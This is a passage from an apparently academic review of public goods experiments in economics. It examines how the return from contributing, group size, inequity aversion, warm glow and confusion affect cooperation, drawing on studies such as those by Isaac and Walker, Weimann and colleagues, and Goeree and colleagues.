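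Of the 106 people who finished, 74 per cent changed their strategy at least once. In the games where two defectors earned 400 each, raising the gain from defecting from 100 to 300 reduced the share of conditional cooperators from 44 to 27 per cent when the partner's loss was smaller, and from 48 to 35 per cent when it was larger. In the games where two defectors earned 200 each, the same change reduced the share by only 3 and 4 points. Increasing the partner's loss raised conditional cooperation by between 4 and 8 points. None of these four increases was statistically significant on its own, but a regression on all eight games showed an effect.

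Cooperation changed in the directions Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts, but fewer people cooperated conditionally than it implies. Their distribution of guilt implies that 70 per cent of people should repay cooperation in the four games with the smaller gain, whereas 36 to 48 per cent were conditional cooperators. The results also can't separate guilt from a preference for efficiency, since both predict more cooperation when people gain less by defecting or do more damage by it.

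Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude in the published version of this work, *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, that conditional cooperation depends on the incentives in the game and is not a fixed trait. Random variation in choices could produce the same pattern, so they ran a second study with 64 games per person and jointly estimated how random each person's choices were and how much that person cared about others' payoffs. Most participants put a significantly positive weight on others' payoffs.

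A selfish player can also have a threshold if they hold an unusual belief. *Translucent Players* describes a player who expects a partner to cooperate with probability p, but thinks there is a probability d that the partner would notice a plan to defect and defect too. Defecting saves the cost c but loses an expected dpb, where b is the benefit from the partner's cooperation, so the player cooperates if b/c exceeds 1/(dp). With both probabilities at 0.5, the threshold is 4, the same as for a welfare weight of 0.25. Cooperation rises with b/c even though the player doesn't care about others' earnings or believe that anyone does. The paper does not measure d, and the idea cannot explain why second movers repay cooperation, because their partners have already chosen.

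### When free-riders destroy cooperation

Matching is harder in a group that includes free-riders, because contributors fall behind them and feel envy. Suppose a fraction s of the other players contribute nothing and the rest contribute the same positive amount. For a player who is contributing less than that amount, one more unit costs 1 − m, reduces guilt towards the contributors and increases envy of the free-riders. It is worthwhile if

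guilt × (1 − s) − envy × s ≥ 1 − m

which is the same as

s ≤ (m + guilt − 1) / (envy + guilt)

Fehr and Schmidt use this limit in a proposition about groups whose members know each other's preferences. Let f be the number of players whose guilt is below 1 − m.

- These f players contribute nothing, whatever the others do.
- If f/(n − 1) is greater than m/2, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes.
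- If f/(n − 1) is less than (m + guilt − 1)/(envy + guilt) for every other player, there are also equilibria in which the f players contribute nothing and the others all contribute the same positive amount, up to the whole endowment.

In a group of four, one free-rider is a third of the other players. At m = 0.4, that share exceeds m/2, which is 0.2, so a single free-rider rules out every cooperative equilibrium. At m = 0.8, m/2 is 0.4, and cooperation is possible with one free-rider but not two. It still requires each of the other three to have a guilt above 0.6 and not much more envy than guilt. Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution has that much guilt, so under their distribution one free-rider is enough to prevent cooperation at either return.

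The return still affects how many groups have no free-riders. If four people are drawn at random from the distribution, the chance that all of them are willing to match is about 3 per cent (0.4⁴) at m = 0.4 and 24 per cent (0.7⁴) at m = 0.8. These are the groups in which cooperation is possible, but contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, and the proposition doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

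Fehr and Schmidt compare these predictions with the last round of repeated experiments, where most people contribute nothing. The predictions are too low for single decisions. Rabin cites a survey in which contributions to one-shot public goods were typically 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. Strangers who meet once don't know each other's preferences, and may expect more people to contribute than actually do. For these strangers, s is the share of free-riders they expect. Someone whose guilt and envy are both 0.6 contributes at m = 0.8 if they expect at least two-thirds of the others to contribute. At m = 0.4, they contribute only if they expect all the others to.

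### How expectations can amplify a small response

Conditional cooperators can turn a small direct effect into a large one. Imagine a large population in which, at m = 0.4, one person in ten contributes everything because they care about efficiency, three contribute nothing, and six contribute whatever they expect the average to be. If expectations are correct, the average A, as a share of the endowment, satisfies

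A = 0.1 + 0.6A

so A is 25 per cent. Now m rises to 0.8, and one of the three free-riders passes their threshold and contributes everything. The equation becomes A = 0.2 + 0.6A, and the average is 50 per cent. The direct effect is 10 points, and the conditional cooperators add another 15. If q is the share of people who match the average, the total effect is the direct effect divided by 1 − q.

How far the average rises depends on what the conditional cooperators expect. If they still expect 25 per cent, it rises only to 35. If they expect that rise but not the further rise from their own response, they contribute 35 per cent and the average reaches 41. People who decide once, with no feedback, have to work this out for themselves, whereas people who play repeatedly can watch contributions rise and adjust. The amplification is also weaker if people contribute less than they expect others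 to. If the six contribute only half of what they expect, the average goes from 14 to 29 per cent.

Inequity aversion could start a rise in contributions even if nobody passes an efficiency threshold. Suppose one person in a group of ten contributes everything at both returns, and the higher return increases the number willing to match the average contribution from four to six. If the rest contribute nothing, the average rises from 17 to 25 per cent of the endowment.

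A higher return may not even need to affect contributions directly. If everyone simply matched the average contribution they expected, any average they all expected would come true. People would then give more at higher returns because they all expected it, even if that expectation came only from habit. Capraro and colleagues don't allow for this, because they trace such expectations to a belief that others care about efficiency. Finding that people expect more cooperation at higher returns therefore wouldn't show why they expect it.

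The table shows what each theory predicts for a single decision in a linear game. For comparison, it also includes random error and a habit of giving half.

| Theory | Average when the return rises | Distribution of contributions | Role of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Stays at zero | Everyone at zero | None |
| Efficiency preference with a fixed weight | Rises if some people's thresholds lie in the range | Peaks at zero and at everything | None |
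| Inequity aversion | Rises even at fixed beliefs, if people expect others to contribute | Peak at zero, with the rest spread according to what people expect | Determine how much willing people give |
| Reciprocity in Rabin's model (two players) | Can rise with m at fixed beliefs; rises with k only if beliefs change | Peaks at zero and at everything | Determine whether a player gives at all |
| Efficiency preferences alongside conditional cooperation | Rises by more than the direct effect if people foresee it | Peaks at zero and at everything, with others in between | Amplify the direct effect |
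| Selfishness with random error | Rises with m, because errors cost less; unchanged by k | Most at zero, fewer at each higher amount | None |
| Habit of giving half | Flat | Peak at half | None |

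## What did repeated public goods experiments find?

Most of the evidence that people contribute more at a higher return comes from games of about ten rounds in which groups stay together. *Divergent evidence on free riding* (Isaac, Walker and Thomas, 1984) introduced the standard version, in which players see the group's total after each round. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether people free-ride at all. The 1984 experiments varied the conditions of a single game and produced a similarly wide range of results, in which free-riding occurred but was not universal.

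### Groups of four and ten

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested groups of 4 and 10 at MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.75 to separate the effect of the return from that of group size. People contributed more at the higher return. Larger groups contributed less if the MPCR fell as the group grew, but Isaac and Walker found no effect of group size alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people care about total earnings, because moving from 4 to 10 members at an MPCR of 0.3 raises b/c from 1.3 to 3.9. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014), in *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, interpret the same results differently. They point out that group size had a strong effect at an MPCR of 0.3 but a weak, insignificant one at 0.75, and that the MPCR mattered much more in groups of four than in groups of ten.

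They also describe an experiment by Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) with groups of four. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 increased contributions a lot, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased them only a little. Fixed welfare weights could produce this pattern, because the first increase changes the behaviour of people with weights between 0.33 and 0.78, while the second affects only people with weights between 0.11 and 0.33, a range about half as wide.

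Goeree and colleagues call the response to the return the most consistent treatment effect in linear public goods games. Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, supports this. A higher MPCR had a positive effect on average contributions, significant at the 5 per cent level, as did communication and keeping groups together. However, the meta-analysis does not independently confirm the early experiments, because Walker is an author of six of the 27 studies, including the two described above.

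*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested when letting players pay to punish each other raises the group's earnings. The study varied 14 features of the game at once, and its 7,100 participants played 360 versions, with MPCRs from 0.06 to 0.7, groups of 2 to 20 and between 1 and 30 rounds. A higher MPCR consistently made punishment more beneficial, but knowing the MPCR did little to improve predictions of what groups with punishment would earn. This doesn't show that the return has little effect on contributions, because the predictions already used how well groups did in the same game without punishment, which reflected any effect of the return on cooperation there.

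Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011) also found in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* that the return affects how well punishment works. By the last round in groups of 40, punishment increased contributions less at an MPCR of 0.04 than at 0.4. When players can punish each other, a higher return may therefore raise contributions partly by making punishment more effective.

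### Groups of up to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the design to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, who received 50 tokens in each round. In 77 of the experiments, the rounds took place over several days and students earned up to three points towards their course grade. In the other ten, which took an hour or two, students earned cash. The table shows the benefit-to-cost ratio for each combination of group size and return.

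| Group size | b/c at m = 0.03 | b/c at m = 0.3 | b/c at m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not run | 1.3 | 9 |
| 10 | not run | 3.9 | 27 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 17 | 117 |
| 100 | not run | 42 | 297 |

Groups of 4 and 10 again contributed more at an MPCR of 0.75 than at 0.3, but groups of 40 and 100 contributed about the same at both. The larger groups contributed more than the smaller ones at 0.3, but group size made no discernible difference at 0.75. With an MPCR of 0.03, groups of 40 contributed as little as the small groups did at 0.3.

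The benefit-to-cost ratio fits these results fairly well. Contributions were low at ratios of 1.2 and 1.3, higher at 9, and no higher at ratios far above that. In the threshold theory, raising the ratio from 9 to 297 affects only people with weights between 0.003 and 0.11, so contributions will hardly change if few people have weights in that range. The multiplier r fits the results less well. It is 3 both for groups of four with a marginal per capita return of 0.75 and for groups of ten with a return of 0.3, but the groups of four contributed more. Their benefit-to-cost ratio is 9, compared with 3.9 for the groups of ten.

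In the multi-day experiments, the computer recorded a contribution of zero for any student who failed to log in. In groups of four, the share of missing decisions reached 60 per cent in later rounds at the low return, but only about 40 per cent at the high one. Part of the measured effect of the return in these experiments therefore came from differences in attendance. Attendance can't explain the whole effect, since Isaac and Walker's cash experiments had given much the same results. When Isaac and colleagues compared small groups from the two sets of experiments round by round, they found a significant difference in only one of 40 comparisons.

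The evidence that the return stops mattering in large groups is weaker, because there were no cash experiments with large groups at an MPCR of 0.75. Three cash experiments with groups of 40 at an MPCR of 0.3 did confirm that large groups contribute a lot.

### Very low returns and the MPCR distance

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are unlikely to provide a public good when each member's contribution has almost no noticeable effect. An MPCR of 0.3 is a poor test of this, because a group of 100 gets back 30 times what it puts in. In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues therefore used MPCRs as low as 0.02. They connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash, and used a video link to show players that the others were real. Players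 received 120 euro cents in each of ten rounds and stayed in the same group.

Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 contributed 23 per cent of their endowments on average, which was not significantly different from the 27 per cent contributed by groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.25. Small changes in the MPCR had large effects. Doubling it from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions from 11 to 20 per cent in groups of 60, and from 13 to 23 per cent in groups of 100. Increasing the group size from 60 to 100 at the same MPCR added only two or three percentage points.

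The lower cost of giving cannot explain much of this response. In a group of 60, doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 reduces the net cost of contributing a cent only from 0.98 to 0.96 cents, while the combined benefit to the others rises from 1.18 to 2.36 cents. It is also hard to explain contributions in these groups with Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. In that model, a player needs a guilt parameter of at least 0.96 to match the others' contributions at an MPCR of 0.04, but nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's suggested distribution has one above 0.6.

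Weimann and colleagues propose that contributions depend on what they call the MPCR distance, which is the gap between the actual MPCR and the lowest one at which contributing benefits the group:

distance = m − 1/n

They argue that a larger distance makes it more obvious that everyone gains if everyone contributes, so conditional cooperators can be more confident that the others have understood this too. Once the advantage is obvious, increasing the distance further should make little difference. They formed this hypothesis after the experiments with groups of 8, 60 and 100 at MPCRs of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.04, and tested it with eight more combinations of group size and MPCR. The table lists all thirteen combinations in order of b/c, with average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

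| Group size | m | b/c | MPCR distance | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.003 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.21 | 0.007 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.21 | 0.010 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.63 | 0.015 | 34.8 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 1.85 | 0.027 | 40.4 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.010 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
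| 8 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 0.125 | 41.8 | 12.6 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.46 | 0.023 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 20.2 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 2.49 | 0.035 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 3.77 | 0.043 | 40.4 | 10.3 | 26.0 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 3.95 | 0.087 | 37.4 | 14.8 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.13 | 0.030 | 39.1 | 7.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 5.32 | 0.095 | 41.9 | 18.3 | 30.6 |

The distance and the benefit-to-cost ratio are related by

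b/c = 1 + n × distance / (1 − m)

At the same distance, a larger group therefore usually has a higher b/c. A group of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 and a group of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 are both at a distance of 0.01, but b/c is 1.21 in the smaller group and 2.02 in the larger one. The welfare weight needed to contribute therefore falls from 0.82 to 0.50. The two groups should contribute the same if contributions depend on distance, but the larger group should contribute more if they depend on b/c, provided some people have weights between 0.50 and 0.82.

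Over all ten rounds, the smaller groups contributed 12.0 per cent and the larger groups 13.4 per cent, which is close to what the distance predicts. In the first round, however, they contributed 25.3 and 32.1 per cent. That gap is in the direction b/c predicts and, with eight groups of each kind, is about twice its standard error.

In Weimann and colleagues' regressions, a curve in the distance fitted best in eight of twelve cases, ahead of group size, the MPCR and the multiplier. They did not test b/c. Across the thirteen combinations in the table, the rank correlation with average contributions is 0.94 for the distance and 0.85 for b/c. Most of this difference comes from the groups of eight, which contributed more than expected from their b/c. Without them, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.92. Players in the groups of eight could also influence each other most easily.

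The experiments also did not vary how obvious the advantage of cooperation was while keeping the payoffs the same, so they can't show whether the distance affects contributions by making that advantage obvious. Experiments with much larger groups could better separate the effect of the distance from that of b/c. Increasing the group size from 1,000 to 10,000 at an MPCR of 0.04 leaves the distance at almost 0.04 but raises b/c from 42 to 417.

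### A contribution can be a signal

Isaac and colleagues outline a model of a selfish player who contributes to encourage later contributions by others, and who looks ahead to the next round instead of reasoning backwards from the last one. The player considers contributing g tokens in this round and the next, and regards this as a success if they earn more than their endowment e in the next round. If the others contribute X tokens between them in that round, success requires

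e − g + m(g + X) > e

which means that X must exceed g(1 − m)/m. Dividing by the number of other players gives the average amount that each of them must contribute:

g × (1 − m) / [(n − 1)m]

The model assumes that players contribute more when this amount is lower, because they think success is more likely. In a group of four, each of the others must contribute 0.78 tokens for every token the player contributes at an MPCR of 0.3, but only 0.11 at an MPCR of 0.75. In a group of 100, the amount falls only from 0.023 to 0.003. Isaac and colleagues suggest that this difference is too small to affect behaviour noticeably, which would explain why the return seemed not to matter in large groups. To test this idea, they ran the groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03, which raises the amount to 0.83. Contributions were low, as they had predicted.

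The requirement per token is c/b. A player who cares about total earnings contributes if their welfare weight is above this same value, so the two motives predict the same response to the return and to group size. Isaac and colleagues found that contributions were significantly lower when the requirement was higher, but this is equally good evidence that people care about total earnings and expect nothing in return.

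They acknowledge that their definition of success is arbitrary and that the model treats a large gain the same as a tiny one. The model also doesn't restrict what players believe, so a player may expect a response that never comes.

This matters most in large groups, where signals are hard to notice. Players in the German experiments saw only their group's average contribution. A player who switched from contributing nothing to contributing everything raised that average by 12.5 percentage points in a group of eight, but by only one point in a group of 100. Weimann and colleagues consider signaling nearly impossible in a group of 100, yet contributions there followed much the same course as in groups of eight. The strong response to the return in large groups is therefore better evidence of some other motive than the same response in small groups would be, though players may have overestimated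 their own influence.

### The decline over rounds and the last round

Contributions usually start at a third to a half of the endowment and fall from round to round, possibly because people gradually learn that contributing loses money. To test this, Isaac and colleagues ran longer games with groups of ten at an MPCR of 0.3, and gave players a sheet explaining which choices earned the most for an individual and for the group. Contributions fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent in two games of 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19.2 per cent in one game of 60 rounds.

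Contributions fell more slowly in longer games. The players in the 60-round game began by contributing half, even though they had already played three games, including one of 40 rounds. If people were only learning from experience, their contributions should depend on the number of rounds they had already played, not the number remaining. Their behaviour makes more sense if they saw a reason to contribute while many rounds remained. But there were only three of these long games, and the same people played in more than one.

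Another explanation, from Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), is that many people try to match what others contribute but fall slightly short, so each round's average is lower than the last. Weimann and colleagues adopted this explanation and ran some games without telling players what the others had contributed. Contributions fell less in those games, which suggests that the usual decline is partly a reaction to what people see others do.

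Individual players' contributions often rose and fell sharply between rounds. Isaac and colleagues interpret this as a possible attempt to signal, but random variation would look the same.

In the last round, the German groups still contributed between 3 and 18 per cent, and more at higher returns. In groups of 40, contributions were 5 per cent at an MPCR of 0.04, 7 per cent at 0.06 and 18 per cent at 0.12. Groups of 30 and 60 showed a similar increase. Signalling can't directly explain this increase, because there were no later rounds in which to influence others.

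Signalling could still indirectly explain why players contributed more in the tenth round at higher returns, even though they had no later rounds to influence. At higher returns, players had seen others contribute more in the first nine rounds, possibly because of signalling, and those who match others would then contribute more in the tenth. First-round contributions can't be a response to what others gave earlier, but the first round is also when players have the most future rounds to influence. Experiments in which players decide only once avoid both problems.

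Last-round contributions also help test the prediction that people contribute either everything or nothing. In the groups of 100 that Isaac and colleagues studied, first-round contributions did not cluster at these extremes, but in the tenth and last round 37 to 39 per cent of players contributed nothing and 15 to 20 per cent contributed everything. The peak at zero is hard to interpret because the computer entered zeros for absent students, and these made up 35 to 45 per cent of decisions in the later rounds. Full contributions are stronger evidence, because those students had to log in and choose to contribute all their tokens when nobody could respond.

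## Do people give more because others gain more or because giving costs less?

A rise in the MPCR makes giving cheaper and also increases what others gain, so higher contributions don't show which change people respond to. In 1992 Carter, Drainville and Poulin separated the two by paying the giver one amount for each contributed token (the internal return) and each other member a different amount (the external return). They used groups of four, with a high and a low value of each return. According to Goeree and colleagues, contributions rose with both returns, and more strongly with the internal one. But Carter's team ran only one session of 20 people for each combination of returns, and the groups kept changing, so the players influenced each other and can't be treated as 20 independent observations.

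### Ten games with separate returns

Goeree and colleagues extended the design to ten games without feedback. Each of the 32 students had 25 tokens per game, and the net cost of contributing a token was 5 cents minus the internal return. The last column of the table gives the predictions of a model explained below.

| Group size | Internal return (cents) | External return (cents) | b/c | Mean tokens given | Median | Model |
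|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7.7 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 14 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.7 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 11.7 | 14 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 10.6 | 11 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 14.3 | 17 | 14.8 |

In groups of four, two of the games were ordinary public goods games, in which each token returned the same amount to the giver as to every other member. Contributions rose from 4.9 tokens when that amount was 2 cents (an MPCR of 0.4) to 10.6 when it was 4 cents (an MPCR of 0.8). When only the return to the giver rose to 4 cents, students gave 10.7 tokens. Lowering the cost of giving therefore produced the whole increase by itself, and doubling the return to the others too added nothing.

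In other games, the students did give more when the external return was higher. When giving cost 3 cents, raising the external return from 2 to 6 cents increased contributions in groups of four from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens. When giving cost 1 cent, the same change increased them from 10.7 to 14.3. Both increases were statistically significant.

Goeree and colleagues conclude that the cost of giving has the strongest effect, but this depends on how one compares the changes. Raising the internal return by 2 cents cuts the cost from 3 cents to 1, which raises b/c from 2 to 6. Tripling the benefit raises b/c by the same amount. In groups of four, cutting the cost added 5.8 tokens and tripling the benefit added 5.6. In pairs, the increases were 4.0 and 5.0 tokens. These results are close to the equal effects that the threshold theory predicts, since a player with a fixed welfare weight responds only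 to the ratio.

The individual choices fit that theory less well. A player who followed it would give the same amount at a cost of 1 cent and a benefit of 6 as at a cost of 3 and a benefit of 18. In groups of four, 15 students gave more when giving cost less, 10 gave more when it did more good, and only 7 gave the same amount, including 3 who gave nothing in any game. The averages were therefore similar even though some people responded mainly to cost and others mainly to benefit, with some random variation.

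The theory also predicts that people give everything or nothing, but about 80 per cent of the 320 choices were in between. When the MPCR rose from 0.4 to 0.8, 25 of the 32 students gave more, but the number giving nothing fell only from seven to four and the number giving everything rose from none to one. The average rose because many people gave somewhat more.

### A welfare weight with mistakes

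Goeree and colleagues account for amounts in the middle by combining a fixed welfare weight with random mistakes. Contributing one more token changes a player's utility, in cents, by

s = a × (total benefit to the others) − (net cost to the player)

where a is the welfare weight. Under logit choice, the player may choose any amount, and the probability of giving x tokens is proportional to

exp(s × x / μ)

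The error parameter μ determines how likely the player is to make mistakes. If it is very large, every amount is about equally likely, and the average contribution is 12.5 tokens. If it is close to zero, the player almost always makes the best choice. In between, mistakes are more frequent when they cost less.

An estimated weight of 0.10 and μ of 19 cents fit the students' choices best. That weight implies a threshold ratio of 10.

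At an MPCR of 0.4, s is 0.10 × 6 − 3 = −2.4 cents. Giving all 25 tokens instead of none lowers the player's utility by 60 cents, so in the model, giving nothing is about 24 times as likely as giving everything. At an MPCR of 0.8, s is 0.10 × 12 − 1 = 0.2 cents. Giving everything raises utility by 5 cents, which is small compared with a μ of 19, so giving everything is only 1.3 times as likely as giving nothing. The predicted average rises from 6.4 to 13.1 tokens, but 13.1 is hardly more than a player would give on average by choosing at random.

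Most of this predicted increase occurs because mistakes cost less at the higher MPCR. With no weight on altruism and the same error parameter, the average contribution would still rise from 5.4 to 9.6 tokens, which accounts for 4.2 of the 6.7-token increase. So even in a model that includes some altruism, contributions rise with the MPCR mostly because giving costs less.

Mistakes alone can't explain the effect of the external return, because that return doesn't change what a mistake costs. The model also overstates the effect of cost in one comparison, between two games played in pairs that both have a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. It predicts that students will give 10.2 tokens when the cost is 1 cent and the benefit is 2 cents, but only 6.4 when the cost is 3 cents and the benefit is 6. The students gave slightly less in the cheaper game, 6.7 tokens compared with 7.7 in the other.

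Goeree and colleagues also estimated a separate weight for each of the 29 students who ever contributed. The weights ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45 and averaged 0.12. Six were negative, but only one of those was statistically significant. If the weights were exact and nobody made mistakes, no student would contribute at a ratio of 2, and 21 of the 32 would contribute everything at a ratio of 12. But only one student contributed everything at an MPCR of 0.8. The weights therefore summarise how generous each student was on average, but poorly predict the ratio at which a student would switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

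Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion fit these data less well. The estimate for envy was −0.22, which implies that people liked others to earn more than themselves. The estimate for guilt was only 0.05. Goeree and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion may matter more in bargaining, where people focus on how to divide a sum.

### Warm glow

Contributions differed between games with the same cost, ranging from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens at a cost of 3 cents and from 6.7 to 14.5 at a cost of 1 cent. They should have been the same if players gave only for the warm glow, because such players ignore both the external return and the number of people who receive it. Larger groups also gave more in three of the four comparisons that kept both returns the same.

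A warm-glow model can at best predict the average contribution at each cost, which is 7.7 tokens at 3 cents and 11.6 at 1 cent. Its average squared error across the ten games was 5.8, compared with 3.0 for the welfare-weight model. When Goeree and colleagues included both motives, the welfare weight remained significant, at 0.14, but the warm-glow term did not differ significantly from zero.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their groups of four, a token in the pool paid V points to every member, where V was 3, 6, 10 or 15. A kept token paid its owner r points, a random number from 1 to 20 that changed with every decision. Contributing therefore costs r − V and benefits the other three by 3V in total. Two motives give different limits on r:

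- a player with a welfare weight of a contributes if r is below V + 3aV;
- a player who gets a warm glow worth w points contributes if r is below V + w.

With a weight of 0.1, the limit is 3.9 when V is 3 and 19.5 when V is 15, so the player will sacrifice up to 0.9 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second. With a warm glow of 2 points, the limits are 5 and 17, so the player will sacrifice up to 2 points in either case. Palfrey and Prisbrey found that warm glow was small on average and differed between people, and they statistically rejected an effect of altruism.

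An earlier version of their analysis, *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), shows that people gave up little by contributing. The single rule that best described all the choices was to contribute when r was at most 1.1 times V, and it misclassified 12.5 per cent of them. If people accepted the extra tenth out of concern for the other three members, the welfare weight would be about 0.03 and the threshold ratio about 30.

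Differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. Goeree and colleagues' students saw external returns from 2 to 12 cents on the same handout and could easily compare them. Palfrey and Prisbrey's participants had the same V for twenty decisions in a row while their own cost changed every time, which would draw their attention to the cost. They also saw what others contributed. When r was below V, contributing earned the player money, so participants got practice comparing r and V. That may have reduced the mistakes that look like altruism in other experiments.

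### How much of giving is confusion?

Some people may contribute because they don't realise that it loses them money. A purely selfish player who understood the game would contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that, so such mistakes can only raise contributions. Measuring them requires a control condition that removes the reasons for generosity, because confused and generous players would produce the same results in the ordinary game however often it was repeated.

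In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) paid people according to their rank. In groups of five with an MPCR of 0.5, the player who earned the most in the game received 95 cents per round and the one who earned the least received 65. Free-riding was still the best way to make money, but the group's total pay was fixed, so others gained whatever one player gave up. The benefit-to-cost ratio was therefore 1, and only someone who valued others' money at least as much as their own would contribute.

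Over ten rounds, people contributed 44 per cent of their endowments in the ordinary game, 13 per cent when paid by rank, and 23 per cent when paid as usual but given information about ranks. Andreoni compared how many people contributed anything at all, and attributed 33 per cent of cooperation to confusion and 43 per cent to kindness. The remaining 23 per cent could have been either.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) told participants that their three partners were computers and, before each decision, how much the computers would contribute. People still gave 29 per cent of their tokens, compared with 53 per cent when they played with other people. On this measure, confusion accounts for about half of all contributions. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some participants may have wanted to benefit the experimenter or avoid looking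 greedy.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, applied the same control to the strategy method. With computers as partners, people divided into the same types as they do with human partners, and about half were conditional cooperators. A wish to treat others fairly can't explain why someone would match a computer's contributions. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game, even though everyone had answered control questions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied what players could learn between rounds and found that contributions fell most when people could see their own payoffs. More than half of participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible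 for themselves.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, responded by training people more thoroughly. Participants could not start until they had answered all the control questions correctly. When then asked how much to contribute to earn the most, only 2.5 per cent in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other answered incorrectly. People contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who still gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

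Two published letters disputed this conclusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of the participants in one of the experiments answered incorrectly when asked, in a question from the 2016 study, whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Wang and colleagues' own question covered only the case where the others contribute 30 units. Someone could correctly answer "nothing" to that question and still believe that contributing would pay if the others gave more, or that the others would respond within the same round.

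Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiments had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that training reduced confusion. They also noted that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

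Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested for confusion more directly in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* by telling some participants which strategies earn the most for an individual and for the group. This had no significant effect on their contributions or on what they expected of others. If half of all contributions came from people who didn't know that giving loses money, the explanation should have reduced contributions. People who give to computers may therefore know which choice earns the most and have some other reason for not making it.

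### Do contributions to computers rise with the return?

The dispute is mostly about how much people give. Andreoni's experiment and Houser and Kurzban's each used a single MPCR, so neither could show whether confusion also affects the response to the return. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler tested this in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (2005). They repeated Goeree and colleagues' ten games with 23 students who played with each other and 30 who played with computers. The computers copied choices that students had made earlier. Each participant had a sealed envelope containing those choices, to prove that the participant could not change them.

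The table shows the average number of tokens given in the games with groups of four.

| Internal return (cents) | External return (cents) | b/c | With people | With computers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 1.7 |

People contributed more at a higher return whether they played with computers or with other people. Doubling the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 raised contributions by 5.0 tokens with computers and 4.7 with people. Cheaper mistakes could explain this, since the cost of giving also fell. But contributions with computers also rose, from 2.7 to 7.2 tokens, when the external return increased from 2 to 6 cents and the cost of giving stayed at 3 cents. Nobody received the extra return, and a mistake cost the same as before.

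Cotten and colleagues also fitted the model with a welfare weight and mistakes. The estimated weight was 0.054 for people and 0.034 for computers. Both were significantly above zero but not significantly different from each other. Participants had no reason to value a computer's earnings, so a positive weight, including the 0.10 in the original experiment, doesn't by itself show that people care about others.

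Their explanation is that confused people look for clues about what to do. Someone who sees ten games with different numbers may assume the differences matter and give more when the numbers are higher. Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, likewise conclude that confused players take their cues from the payoffs and from what other players do. In their repeated game with computers, people gave less after the computers had given less.

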